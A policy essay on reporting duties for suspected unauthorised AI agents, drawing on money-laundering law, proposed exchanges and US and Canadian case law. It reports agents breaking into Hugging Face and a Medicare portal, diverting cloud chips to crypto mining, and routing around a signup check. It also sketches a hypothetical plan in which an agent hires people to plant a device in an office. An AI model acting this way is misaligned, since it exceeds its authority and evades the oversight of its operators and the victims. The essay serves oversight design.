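The middle row, which covers operators with moderate resources, is more worrying. Only two mechanisms are adequate against them, and both rely on cryptography: hardware that certifies which software it is running, and signed records of the tools an agent has used. Tracing the account is adequate only against the weakest operators. It would be optimistic to assume that an agent is that weak, since some agents have already broken into company and government systems.

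All the opponents Ansari considers are people or organisations, so applying the ratings to an agent acting alone involves some guesswork. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked the readiness scores of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.74 when near misses count as partial agreement and 0.53 when they don't, and warns against reading much into such a small sample.

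### Three lessons from money laundering

Ansari draws three lessons from the rules against money laundering. The first is that customer checks are feasible at very large scale if the law clearly defines which firms must carry them out.

Banking supports this only in part. Ansari describes the checks as "per-transaction", but banks mainly identify a customer when they open an account and then let software scan the transactions. Cloud providers could do the same, which would help because programs send AI companies enormous numbers of requests. It is less clear who the customer is, because some companies rent computing power and resell it, and the original provider may know nothing about the end users. The 2024 proposal had a separate section on foreign resellers for this reason. Being able to file reports also doesn't make them useful, since American firms file millions of suspicious activity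 reports a year that investigators seldom use.

The second lesson is that regulators should adjust reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in legislation. This is sound advice, but the American system is a poor example of it. The threshold for cash reports has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, although prices are now more than seven times as high. The Dutch reform and FinCEN's order for the Mexican border show that adjustment is possible, but it doesn't happen reliably.

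Inflation lowers the real value of the $10,000 reporting threshold each year, so banks report more and more ordinary customers. An outdated threshold for computing power would instead miss models it once covered. Ansari estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. After three years, a developer could reach the same ability with roughly 1/27 of the original amount and stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim anticipated this and called for regular reviews. But even an updated threshold could not separate an unauthorised agent from a student with a rented server, because both may use the same amount of computing power. A sudden change in an account's activity would be a better trigger for a report than any fixed quantity.

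The third lesson is about international coordination. Ansari argues that anti-money-laundering rules survive only because countries built institutions to support them, such as FATF and the Egmont Group, through which financial intelligence units exchange information. The Egmont Group has 166 member units, according to Egan and Heim.

Nobody has tried running the system without these bodies, so the word "only" is hard to test. They do make it harder for a bank to ignore the rules, because other banks may then refuse to deal with it. They have not stopped determined evaders such as North Korea, which has earned money from remote work. Cloud computing has no equivalent institution. Egan and Heim thought the United States could make up for this at first, because American companies own most of the world's large data centres and other countries depend on American chips. The November rule uses that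 dependence to reach data centres abroad. This works for advanced chips, but an agent that needs only an ordinary server can rent one almost anywhere.

### Who has noticed misbehaving agents?

In at least one case, a cloud provider's firewall helped reveal that an agent was misusing computing power. Researchers at Alibaba training an agent called ROME wrote that their first warning came when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their servers. They suspected an ordinary break-in, but the agent had connected to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

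The firewall reacted to suspicious network traffic. Identity checks would not have helped, because the customer was a known research team with authorised access. A computing threshold would not have helped either, because a team that trains AI is expected to use a lot of chips. The alert went to the customer, who could investigate at once. This case was unusually favourable because the provider and the customer belonged to the same group of companies.

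The outsiders who noticed incidents in summer 2026 were the agents' targets, not cloud providers watching their own customers. Hugging Face does rent out computing power, but it detected OpenAI's agents because they had broken into its systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records. So far, targets and developers have been better placed than cloud providers to see what an agent was doing.

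Well-documented cases of an agent running up a cloud bill without permission are harder to find, perhaps because owners have little reason to publicise them. Suppose the agent with the slow laptop rents a server with eight advanced chips on Friday evening, at $3 per chip per hour, and leaves it running until Monday morning. After 60 hours the bill is $1,440. The provider sees a verified customer buying more than usual, which it welcomes, and many honest customers do the same before a deadline.

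An alert to the owner would be a quicker and less clumsy response to that weekend than a report to the government. Some firms already have such alerts. Ansari notes that OpenAI's tools for account administrators include spending warnings. Lawmakers could require providers to turn alerts on by default for accounts that agents use, and to send them to a person through a channel the agent can't read. A provider can also shut down a server within minutes, whereas a bank's report does not stop the money from moving.

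That leaves fewer cases to report to the government. A provider might have to report when an account is attacking other systems and no accountable person answers for it, or when the owner replies that the agent has escaped their control. Both are much closer to the facts banks report than an unusual bill is, and neither requires the provider to read its customers' data.

### Private hardware and lax providers

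The main objection to any duty on cloud providers is that people can avoid using them. Ansari points out that when someone runs an open-weight model on a privately owned computer, there is no commercial provider to monitor it. Such models are also improving, and developers are finding ways to run them on cheaper machines. Other users may move to providers in countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, privacy-conscious customers might leave American companies, weakening both the companies and the scheme.

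This objection is close to decisive for a human criminal with a good computer at home, but it has less force for an agent that has escaped its operator, because the agent has no hardware of its own. It has to rent a machine, break into one or persuade somebody to provide one, and each of these gives another person a chance to notice. If an AI company keeps the agent's model private, the agent also can't run elsewhere without stealing the model's files. As long as it depends on the company's service, the company can see its requests and cut it off.

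Egan and Heim argue that their scheme need not catch everybody to be useful, and the same could apply here. Extra checks slow an agent down and leave records, even if it eventually gets past them. But the delay may be short. When Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get a PyPI account, the need for a phone number held it up only until it found another email provider. A check that most providers carry out may therefore do little more than send an agent to the others. Extra checks would help most against agents that give up easily or whose owners are paying attention, and least against an agent that keeps looking for a way around each refusal.

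The more common gap may be an agent that runs on its user's own computer. Someone could give an open-weight model a payment card and a task, then leave it running overnight. If the agent exceeded its instructions, no cloud provider would see it, because it wouldn't need a rented server. But it would still have to hire someone for physical work, such as photographing a loading bay, and the freelance platform might then be the only company with a chance to notice.

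## Who would receive the reports, and what could they piece together?

A platform that notices one unusual job still sees only that job. An agent could split a plan among several workers, platforms and AI models, so that each handles a piece that looks harmless. The strongest reason for sending reports to a central body is that it could put the pieces together.

Attackers have already split work between AI models. In a report for the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) mention a break-in at Mexican government and water systems that relied on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Each company could presumably see only what its own model had done.

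### Five errands and one building

Suppose an unauthorised agent wants somebody to connect a small device to a company's office network. Over one week it places five orders.

| Errand | Who sees it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the entrance and loading bay | Freelance platform A | A property agent needs pictures |
| Phone reception and ask which firm cleans the offices | Freelance platform B | A rival cleaning firm wants the contract |
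| Print two shirts with the cleaning firm's logo | An online printer | The firm has new staff |
| Write a letter introducing a new cleaner | An AI company | A manager wants to save time |
| Take a parcel to the third floor and plug in what is inside | Freelance platform C | Somebody is replacing a router |

Together, the orders look like a plan to get a stranger into the office in a cleaner's uniform. The building's address connects the photographs, the phone call and the parcel, and the cleaning firm's name connects the shirts and the letter. Only the receptionist's answer links the two groups, so a central reader would need the workers' messages as well as the listings.

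To link the errands, the reader would also need at least two reports, and each firm has little reason to file one. Suppose each of the five firms has a 5% chance of reporting its errand, independently of the others. The chance of at least two reports is then 1 − 0.95⁵ − (5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴), or about 2%. If each firm has a 20% chance of reporting, this rises to 26%, and at 50% it reaches 81%. But firms that reported half of all such errands would overwhelm the central body with reports about real property agents and real cleaners. Linking is therefore more promising for jobs that already look slightly odd than for jobs that look normal.

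### How banks compare notes

Banks have the same problem when a launderer moves money through several of them. FinCEN's central database solves part of it by letting an investigator find reports from different banks about one person. Banks can also share information directly with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. RegReport's *FinCEN updates guidance on banks’ USA PATRIOT Act info sharing with others* (2026) explains that this section protects them from liability when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism.

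Sharing is voluntary. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified that banks may share in real time and that sharing can cover suspected fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. A bank doesn't need a reason to think the other bank has dealt with the customer, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. This is useful because a bank often can't tell where the money went next. In some situations a bank may also share with foreign firms, including its own affiliates.

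According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, FinCEN promotes sharing as a way to untangle "layered" transactions, in which money passes through several firms to hide its origin. Sharing can also clear a customer. If another bank said the owner of the repair shop had just withdrawn $74,000 of savings in cash, his deposits would look much less suspicious. McGuireWoods (2020) notes that banks that share information may decide no report is necessary, or file one joint report instead of several. A central database can't reduce the number of reports this way, because it receives them only after the banks have filed.

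Freelance platforms cannot use section 314(b), which covers only financial institutions and their associations. FinCEN (2020) lists insurers, precious metals dealers and credit card system operators as eligible. A card company might be able to share its suspicions about a client's payments, but it would not know what the payments were for. Platforms A, B and C would need a similar law before they could safely discuss the building.

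There is surprisingly little evidence of how well linking works. FinCEN strongly encourages banks to share information, but there seem to be no public figures on the cases they have solved by doing so. FinCEN's figures on agencies put in touch with each other and on reports tied to investment scams count links rather than crimes stopped.

The best numbers come from outside banking. Google launched the Global Signal Exchange in 2024 so that companies could pool signs of scams and fraud. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that it has grown from 40 million signals to over 700 million, and that about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisation receiving them. The 60% figure is good evidence that each company sees only some of the signs, but weaker evidence that linking them helps, because new signals may not be useful.

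### Where a report could go

No existing body has the job of receiving reports about clients that seem to be unauthorised agents. The nearest candidates include two that exist only as plans: the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which technology companies drafted in August 2026, and the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which IAPS proposed in May.

| Possible recipient | Who reports to it | What they report | Why it would miss the five errands |
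|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | Financial firms | Suspected financial crime | Platforms don't report to it |
| FBI | Anyone | Suspected crime | Each errand looks lawful |
| EU AI Office | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | The developer may not know about the errands |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Six large AI companies | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | It has no freelance platforms |
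| SAFE (draft) | Members from across the AI industry | Break-ins by AI systems, and near misses | Nobody has broken in yet |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (proposal) | AI companies and cloud providers | Signs of hacking by agents | It would have no freelance platforms |

FinCEN has the most relevant experience, since it already matches names and addresses across millions of secret reports. But its staff specialize in financial crime, and few of them would know how to interpret an agent's listing. An industry body could act faster, for example by having a member close an account, but it could not get a warrant to find out who was behind the account.

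A platform that wanted to report today might also struggle to find where to send its report. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to report flaws in AI models, and that the organisations receiving these reports use incompatible categories. Reporting a flaw to one developer also doesn't speed up reporting it to another.

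### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what its members would have to report:

- an AI system that enters or exploits another organisation's systems without authorisation
- an AI system that breaches confidential information
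- an AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission
- certain near misses

Members would report these events whatever the agent was trying to do. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation "may explain an incident" but would not remove the duty to report it. This rule is sensible because nobody has to guess at an agent's motives. Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used and its permissions.

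A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. By comparison, an American bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on its repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

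SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes as voluntary and confidential. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. Together, these comparisons mix two parts of aviation safety. NASA's system relies on written accounts from pilots, controllers and other staff, while flight recorders are mainly for accident investigators, who work for a different agency.

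A bigger difference is that SAFE has no safe harbour, so a company's report might help somebody sue it. Pilots have a strong reason to report to NASA, because the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia executive, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped to write the draft.

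OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind most of the summer's known incidents, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. SAFE is also still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and no final version seems to have followed.

SAFE would not take a report about the five errands, because hiring a photographer does not involve entering anyone's computer system. It might take one after a worker had plugged in the device, if the agent's operator knew by then. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers", so the police might not hear about it from SAFE.

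### Identifiers, alerts and an exchange

One of IAPS's proposals could let a platform see what an agent's owner had allowed, although the proposals deal with agents that hack rather than agents that hire people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want agents to carry an identifier, a digital credential that other organisations can check against a trusted registry. It would include who developed the agent, who authorised it and what it has permission to do.

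In one example, a hospital uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The agent's identifier names the hospital and limits the agent to submitting claims. When the agent asks for a patient's old insurance records, the insurer can see that the request is outside the agent's permissions, block it and contact the hospital. The hospital then discovers that a malicious instruction had hijacked the agent.

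A freelance platform could do the same. If the identifier permitted an agent only to clean up data, a request for photographs of a loading bay would clearly not match, and the platform would know whom to ask. An identifier would also help a central body connect the five errands, since the same number would appear on all the orders.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge several limits of agent identifiers. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look like a person and show no identifier. Attackers who run their own models won't use honest identifiers, and others may steal identifiers or change them often. Current systems are better at proving who operates an agent than what the agent is allowed to do. Dozens of incompatible designs exist, and none is clearly ahead.

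A missing identifier would be a warning sign only where most legitimate clients had one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks, where an organisation can insist that every outside agent identify itself. On a freelance site, most clients without an identifier would be people. Owners might also grant their agents very broad permissions to avoid interruptions, so almost nothing would count as a mismatch.

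IAPS's second idea is a common format for public alerts about agents. AI companies already publish reports on misuse, but often months late, and they leave out details such as the model version. The new format would have companies focus more on features that are hard for an agent to change, such as its methods and tools, than on internet addresses, which it can change in moments. For the five errands, a useful alert would describe the pattern of a uniform, a letter and a delivery rather than the name on the account.

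These alerts would be public, whereas suspicious activity reports are secret. A public alert reaches small platforms that would never join an exchange, but agents can read it too. It also must not name a client who may be innocent. Platforms could describe patterns in public alerts and name clients only in confidential reports.

The proposed exchange would collect signals from AI companies and cloud providers around the world and look for connections. It might even place sensors in members' systems. American electricity companies already have a similar programme that sends data on their network traffic to a central team and covers about 70% of the North American market. But they share data about attacks on themselves, while AI companies would be sharing data about their customers, possibly including private conversations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that competition and privacy laws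 could hinder the exchange.

They also argue that the Frontier Model Forum can't do this job because its membership rules exclude cloud platforms. The exclusion matters less in practice, because the companies behind the three largest cloud businesses are already represented. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the forum, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind among the forum's six members. Members have shared information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. Adding freelance platforms to either body would be a much bigger change, because these platforms know little about AI models and see a different kind of evidence.

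### Laws about developers' own incidents

The state laws on AI incidents set short deadlines for reporting but high thresholds for what must be reported. California officials said that SB 53 did not require the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face to be reported, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants lawmakers to include near misses in the reporting rules, require better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and test safe harbours for companies that report early.

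These laws would also make it hard to connect small events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 treats each incident separately. Some of its thresholds are very high, such as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. By contrast, the EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms require a firm to add together incidents with the same cause.

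Gomez and colleagues built criteria that group AI incidents in this way and tried them on ten cases. One case involved fake sexual images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. The researchers say the grouping allowed this case to pass their test for severe harm. But they also report that the case did not reach the required level in any single category of harm, so the grouping alone may not have been enough. Grouping by cause would be harder still for the five errands, because nobody would know one agent was behind them until somebody had linked them.

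No federal law fills the gap. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework for advanced models the White House showed companies in August 2026 had no process for publicly reporting incidents. Officials did not let the companies photograph the document, so some companies were working from memory.

All these rules, including New York's, which apply from January 2027, cover only what a developer's own system did, so a platform with a suspicious client has no report to file under them. Lowering the thresholds would not change that.

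### Ninety-two days in Australia

The Medicare breach shows how long it can take for a report to reach the people who need it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

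| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| **Total** | **92** |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle stage. With a limit of four business days from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 18 August, 23 days earlier than it did. The longest delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

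OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. The main harm from the delay was that the weakness stayed open. The agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and for 12 weeks anyone else who found the flaw could have done the same, while the agency didn't know it needed fixing. In Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), the prime minister complains about how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

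The attempt on the health institute is a small example of what linking could offer. If the institute had noticed the attempt and warned other agencies, Services Australia might have been watching for the agent. But the agent seems to have moved from one target to the next within hours, so the warning would have had to travel automatically between the agencies' computers. An email to a public inbox would have arrived too late.

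### Who would read them?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that setting up a way to receive reports does not create the capacity to act on them, and that broad definitions bring in so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. The forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions, but the experience of financial intelligence units supports the warning.

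In 2017 Germany moved its financial intelligence unit from the federal police to the customs service. Banks had also sent their reports to the state police, but now all reports had to go through the new unit, which at first had too few staff and limited access to police data. The number of reports rose from about 60,000 in 2017 to about 300,000 in 2021. Late in 2022 it emerged that the unit had a backlog of roughly 100,000 reports, and its head left the post.

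The German unit was meant to spare the police from reading weak reports, but when it fell behind, it kept strong ones from them too. American investigators can search FinCEN's database themselves, so they can find reports that nobody at FinCEN has read.

Even a small shortage of staff soon causes long delays. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 reports a month and can read 9,000. After a year it has 12,000 unread reports, and if it reads them in order, a new one will wait about 40 days. With that delay, a four-day deadline for the platform would achieve very little.

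A body that receives reports on AI-directed tasks could fall behind much faster. If one task in 10,000 is harmful, screening rules like those for RentAHuman would flag about 407,000 of the 100 million tasks on a large platform each month. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take about 102,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 600 people. The platform would have to do most of the checking before it reported anything.

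Software could do some of the reading. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort security alerts, and a simple program could compare addresses and phone numbers in reports that no person had opened. This would catch the three errands at one building if the platforms had reported them. But a large office block may also attract dozens of innocent deliveries and photographers every week. An agent could also mislead an AI reader by hiding instructions in the listings it writes, since the reports would quote them.

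The central body could also collect fewer reports and ask more questions, as American investigators do when they ask banks about a suspect under section 314(a). After one worrying report about an AI-directed task, it could ask every platform for recent jobs at the same address. One report from any of the five firms would then be enough to start an inquiry, instead of two. If each firm had a 5% chance of filing a report, the chance of discovering the plan would rise from about 2% to as much as 23%.

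This would leave most records with the platforms, so the central body would have fewer reports to read and less data to lose in a break-in. Platforms would have to keep old listings and messages searchable and answer the body's questions within hours. The body would also need to ask only when it had a serious reason for suspicion. Otherwise an ordinary request, such as a property agent ordering a photograph, could prompt a search of every platform in the country.

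## Can the law require such reports?

American law could probably require freelance platforms and cloud providers to report some AI-directed tasks, but requiring AI companies to search their customers' conversations for such tasks would be much harder. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a private firm that searches for its own reasons. Whether a reporting requirement is constitutional therefore depends largely on what a firm would have to search and whether the government made it do so.

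### Why the Bank Secrecy Act survived

Soon after the Act took effect, a bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, arguing that a bank that keeps records on the government's orders acts as the government's agent and seizes customers' papers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

The Court held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because investigators could see the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. It also noted that the bank was a party to every transaction it recorded, and that many banks already kept such records. Reports of cash transactions above $10,000 went to the government without a subpoena, but the Court upheld these too. It reasoned that companies have no absolute right to conduct their affairs in secret, and that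 the information was "sufficiently described and limited in nature".

The Court did not decide whether the cash reports violated the depositors' rights, because none of the depositors claimed to have made a cash transaction large enough to be reported. Nor did it consider suspicious activity reports, which did not yet exist. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". The government would have lost if both had voted the other way. Justice Douglas, who dissented, imagined similar reports from "all our bookstores, all our hardware and retail stores". A reporting duty for platforms and online printers would go part of the way toward what he described.

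The U.S. Supreme Court settled most of the remaining legal questions for banks in *United States v. Miller* (1976). After officials found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller, investigators subpoenaed his bank records, and his banks handed them over without telling him. The Court held that he had no constitutional right to object. It reasoned that the records belonged to the banks, that cheques were "not confidential communications", and that a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will tell the government.

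This rule, called the third-party doctrine, helps explain why Congress can order banks to monitor accounts as well as report on them. A 1978 federal statute gave bank customers some privacy rights but left banks free to report suspected crimes.

### Emails, phone locations and conversations

Later courts have been more protective of digital records, which can reveal more than a cheque does. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that emails stored by a provider deserve more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to phone location records, even though a phone company held them. Police had obtained records of one suspect's movements over 127 days without a warrant. The Court did not overrule *Miller*, so ordinary bank records remain largely unprotected.

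De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in March 2025, applies three factors from *Carpenter* to conversations with AI systems. The first is how revealing the information is, and people tell chatbots intimate things. The second is how much information there is and how many people it covers, and both are growing quickly. The third, whether collection is automatic and hard to avoid, is the weakest for chatbots because users choose what to type.

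The third factor may be stronger for AI agents. An agent left running overnight can produce thousands of lines of instructions and results that its owner never typed or read. The agent has no constitutional rights, but its logs may contain the owner's letters, diary and medical appointments.

De Mello Barreto doesn't conclude that the Constitution forbids every duty to keep records of AI use, only that blanket monitoring would be "constitutionally suspect". The commentary suggests several safeguards:

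- software that scans only for a fixed list of catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon
- a ban on sending the government conversations that the software has not flagged
- deletion after a set period, unless a warrant requires the company to keep the data
- a ban on using the data to pursue lesser offences
- independent oversight, and a right for users to sue over misuse

These safeguards would protect ordinary users, but some would make unauthorised agents harder to find. A list of catastrophic risks would not include a request for photographs of a loading bay. Early deletion would also remove the older records that investigators need to connect several small errands.

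### Reporting without a duty to search

De Mello Barreto compares the banking model with the American rules on child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires online services to report such material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes them to the police. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that this duty can cover AI companies and AI-generated images, and that a company must keep the reported material for a year.

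The law does not require anyone to search, so an online service that has never looked for evidence has nothing to report. A bank that ignores the evidence still has a duty to report.

Courts have accepted the duty largely for this reason, as the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022) shows. In 2014 a money transfer company told Yahoo about ten users who were selling abuse material from the Philippines. Yahoo linked them to more than a hundred other accounts, and later to several hundred more, including Rosenow's. Rosenow argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his messages as agents of the government, and that the court should therefore exclude the evidence.

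Rosenow relied on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, a 1989 case about drug tests on railway workers. Federal rules required some tests and only allowed others. The rules also overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts and barred workers from refusing, so the Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison with railway drug tests, as at least three other federal appeals courts had already done. Online services were free not to search, and could even promise their users not to. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," the court said. Yahoo and Facebook also had business reasons to search, since a reputation for hosting abuse would drive away users and advertisers. Judge Graber dissented, arguing that Yahoo's motives were closely tied to the government's enforcement of criminal law.

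A law that fined platforms for not screening private messages would look more like the railway rules. If courts treated the screening as a government search, prosecutors could lose the evidence. Losing it might matter little when an agent has acted alone and there is nobody to prosecute, but users could still ask a court to block the law.

A law that only requires firms to report what they find lets them avoid work by not looking. De Mello Barreto points out that Meta reports abuse material from public Facebook feeds but can't see what people send on WhatsApp, which is encrypted. AI companies could similarly move their models onto users' own devices. Traverse Legal warns AI companies that inspecting more of what users do may bring more reporting duties, though it does not advise them to stop.

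Many firms look for abuse material anyway, for the reasons Yahoo gave. A freelance platform has less reason to look for unauthorised agents. These agents pay like other clients, and few advertisers would leave because an agent had hired someone for a task such as photographing a loading bay.

### Too many reports here as well

The clearing house received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a counting change that let companies combine reports about the same viral image or video. The 2024 reports covered about 29.2 million separate incidents. Even 20.5 million is more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports that American financial firms file in a year, so a reporting law without a duty to search can still produce a large number of reports.

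A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study of the system drew on interviews with police officers, technology companies and staff at the clearing house. Officers said they were overwhelmed and that many reports lacked basic details about the suspect or the file. The law allows reports with fairly little detail. The Ninth Circuit (2023) followed *Rosenow* in a case about Microsoft and noted that the company had to report but did not have to include the file.

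The Stanford researchers found that sorting the reports was an even bigger problem than their number. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single image, with nothing to show which would lead to a child the uploader was abusing and which would lead nowhere. An investigator with reports about two photographs of loading bays would have the same difficulty.

About 5% to 8% of American reports lead to an arrest, depending on the estimate. That is far more than the roughly 0.12% for suspicious activity reports, but the gap overstates how well the online system works, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. A task from an unauthorised agent has no such fingerprint and often breaks no law.

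Investigators may also need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has viewed it. A platform that lets software file its reports could therefore slow down the investigations those reports are meant to prompt, at least when the evidence is in private messages.

### Listings, usage records and conversations

These rulings suggest different answers for different records, though no court has ruled on a reporting duty for AI-directed tasks.

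| Record | Closest precedent | Could the law require a search? | Could it require a report of what the firm finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public job posts and account details | Bank records (*Miller*) | Probably | Probably |
| Private messages between client and worker | Emails (*Warshak*) | Doubtful | Probably |
| A cloud provider's bills and usage records | Bank records (*Miller*) | Probably | Probably |
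| Files on a rented server | Emails (*Warshak*) | Doubtful | Probably, if the provider can see them |
| Conversations with an AI model | Emails and phone locations (*Carpenter*) | Doubtful | Probably, if the duty is narrow |

Public listings are the easiest case, since a client who advertises a job to thousands of strangers can hardly expect privacy. The court in *Rosenow* also found no protected interest in basic subscriber and log-in details. Congress could therefore probably require platforms to screen every listing for requests such as bulk orders of email accounts, and to compare the jobs that each account posts.

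In the loading bay example, however, the most worrying evidence was a private message in which the client later asked when the guards change shift. The worker who received it is free to pass it on, because the client took that risk by sending it. A report button therefore avoids much of the constitutional problem.

The platform has less freedom to send private messages to the government. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts such disclosures, with exceptions for consent, legal process and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The guards' shift pattern probably doesn't qualify as an emergency. Companies often rely on consent given in their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers question whether that consent is enough. A safe harbour for platforms would need to address the Act's restriction as well as protect them from lawsuits.

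A duty on workers raises a different problem, because the Fifth Amendment says that people can't be forced to incriminate themselves. Companies have no such right, as the Court noted in *Shultz*, but gig workers do. A worker who had already delivered the photographs might have to confess to helping with a burglary. Lawmakers could make reporting voluntary for workers, or guarantee that prosecutors would not use a report against the worker who filed it.

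Bills and hours of use resemble bank records, so cloud providers could probably report a good deal without reading their customers' files.

For AI companies, a report-only duty is the safer choice. An "actual knowledge" standard would be hard to meet, because a company rarely knows what an agent's owner has allowed. It would be met if the owner wrote in to say that the agent was out of control. That owner would probably also let the company read the agent's logs, which would remove most of the privacy objection.

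EU law is closer to the report-only model. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. A freelance platform that stores clients' listings would normally count as a hosting service, but it is less clear whether a chatbot would. A platform in the EU might therefore have to report a listing that asked a worker to track down and confront a named person, if it knew about the listing and suspected such a crime. The loading bay example would probably not meet the threshold. EU data protection law would also limit what the platform could collect and how long it could keep it.

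### Canada's debate about calling the police

No government appears to have passed a law specifically requiring AI companies to report dangerous users to the police. Canada has come close since February 2026, when eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) describes how OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet their internal threshold and banned the account instead.

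Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, warned that a duty to report every suspicion was "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). She wanted any law to be narrow, requiring reports only when there was deep concern about safety. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026), Geist opposed using an online harms law for this purpose.

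In June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot operators to have crisis measures for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. But the bill sets no threshold for calling the police, and Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* criticises it for leaving that to later regulations. Operators would not have to search for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, although regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material.

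A commentary in The Epoch Times predicts that companies will monitor and report too much, because their duties are unclear and fines could reach 3% of global revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, more than FinCEN's fine on TD Bank. Takáts's model links this combination of unclear duties and large fines to defensive filing. The bill's supporters could reply that regulations may still set a clear threshold. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

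The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

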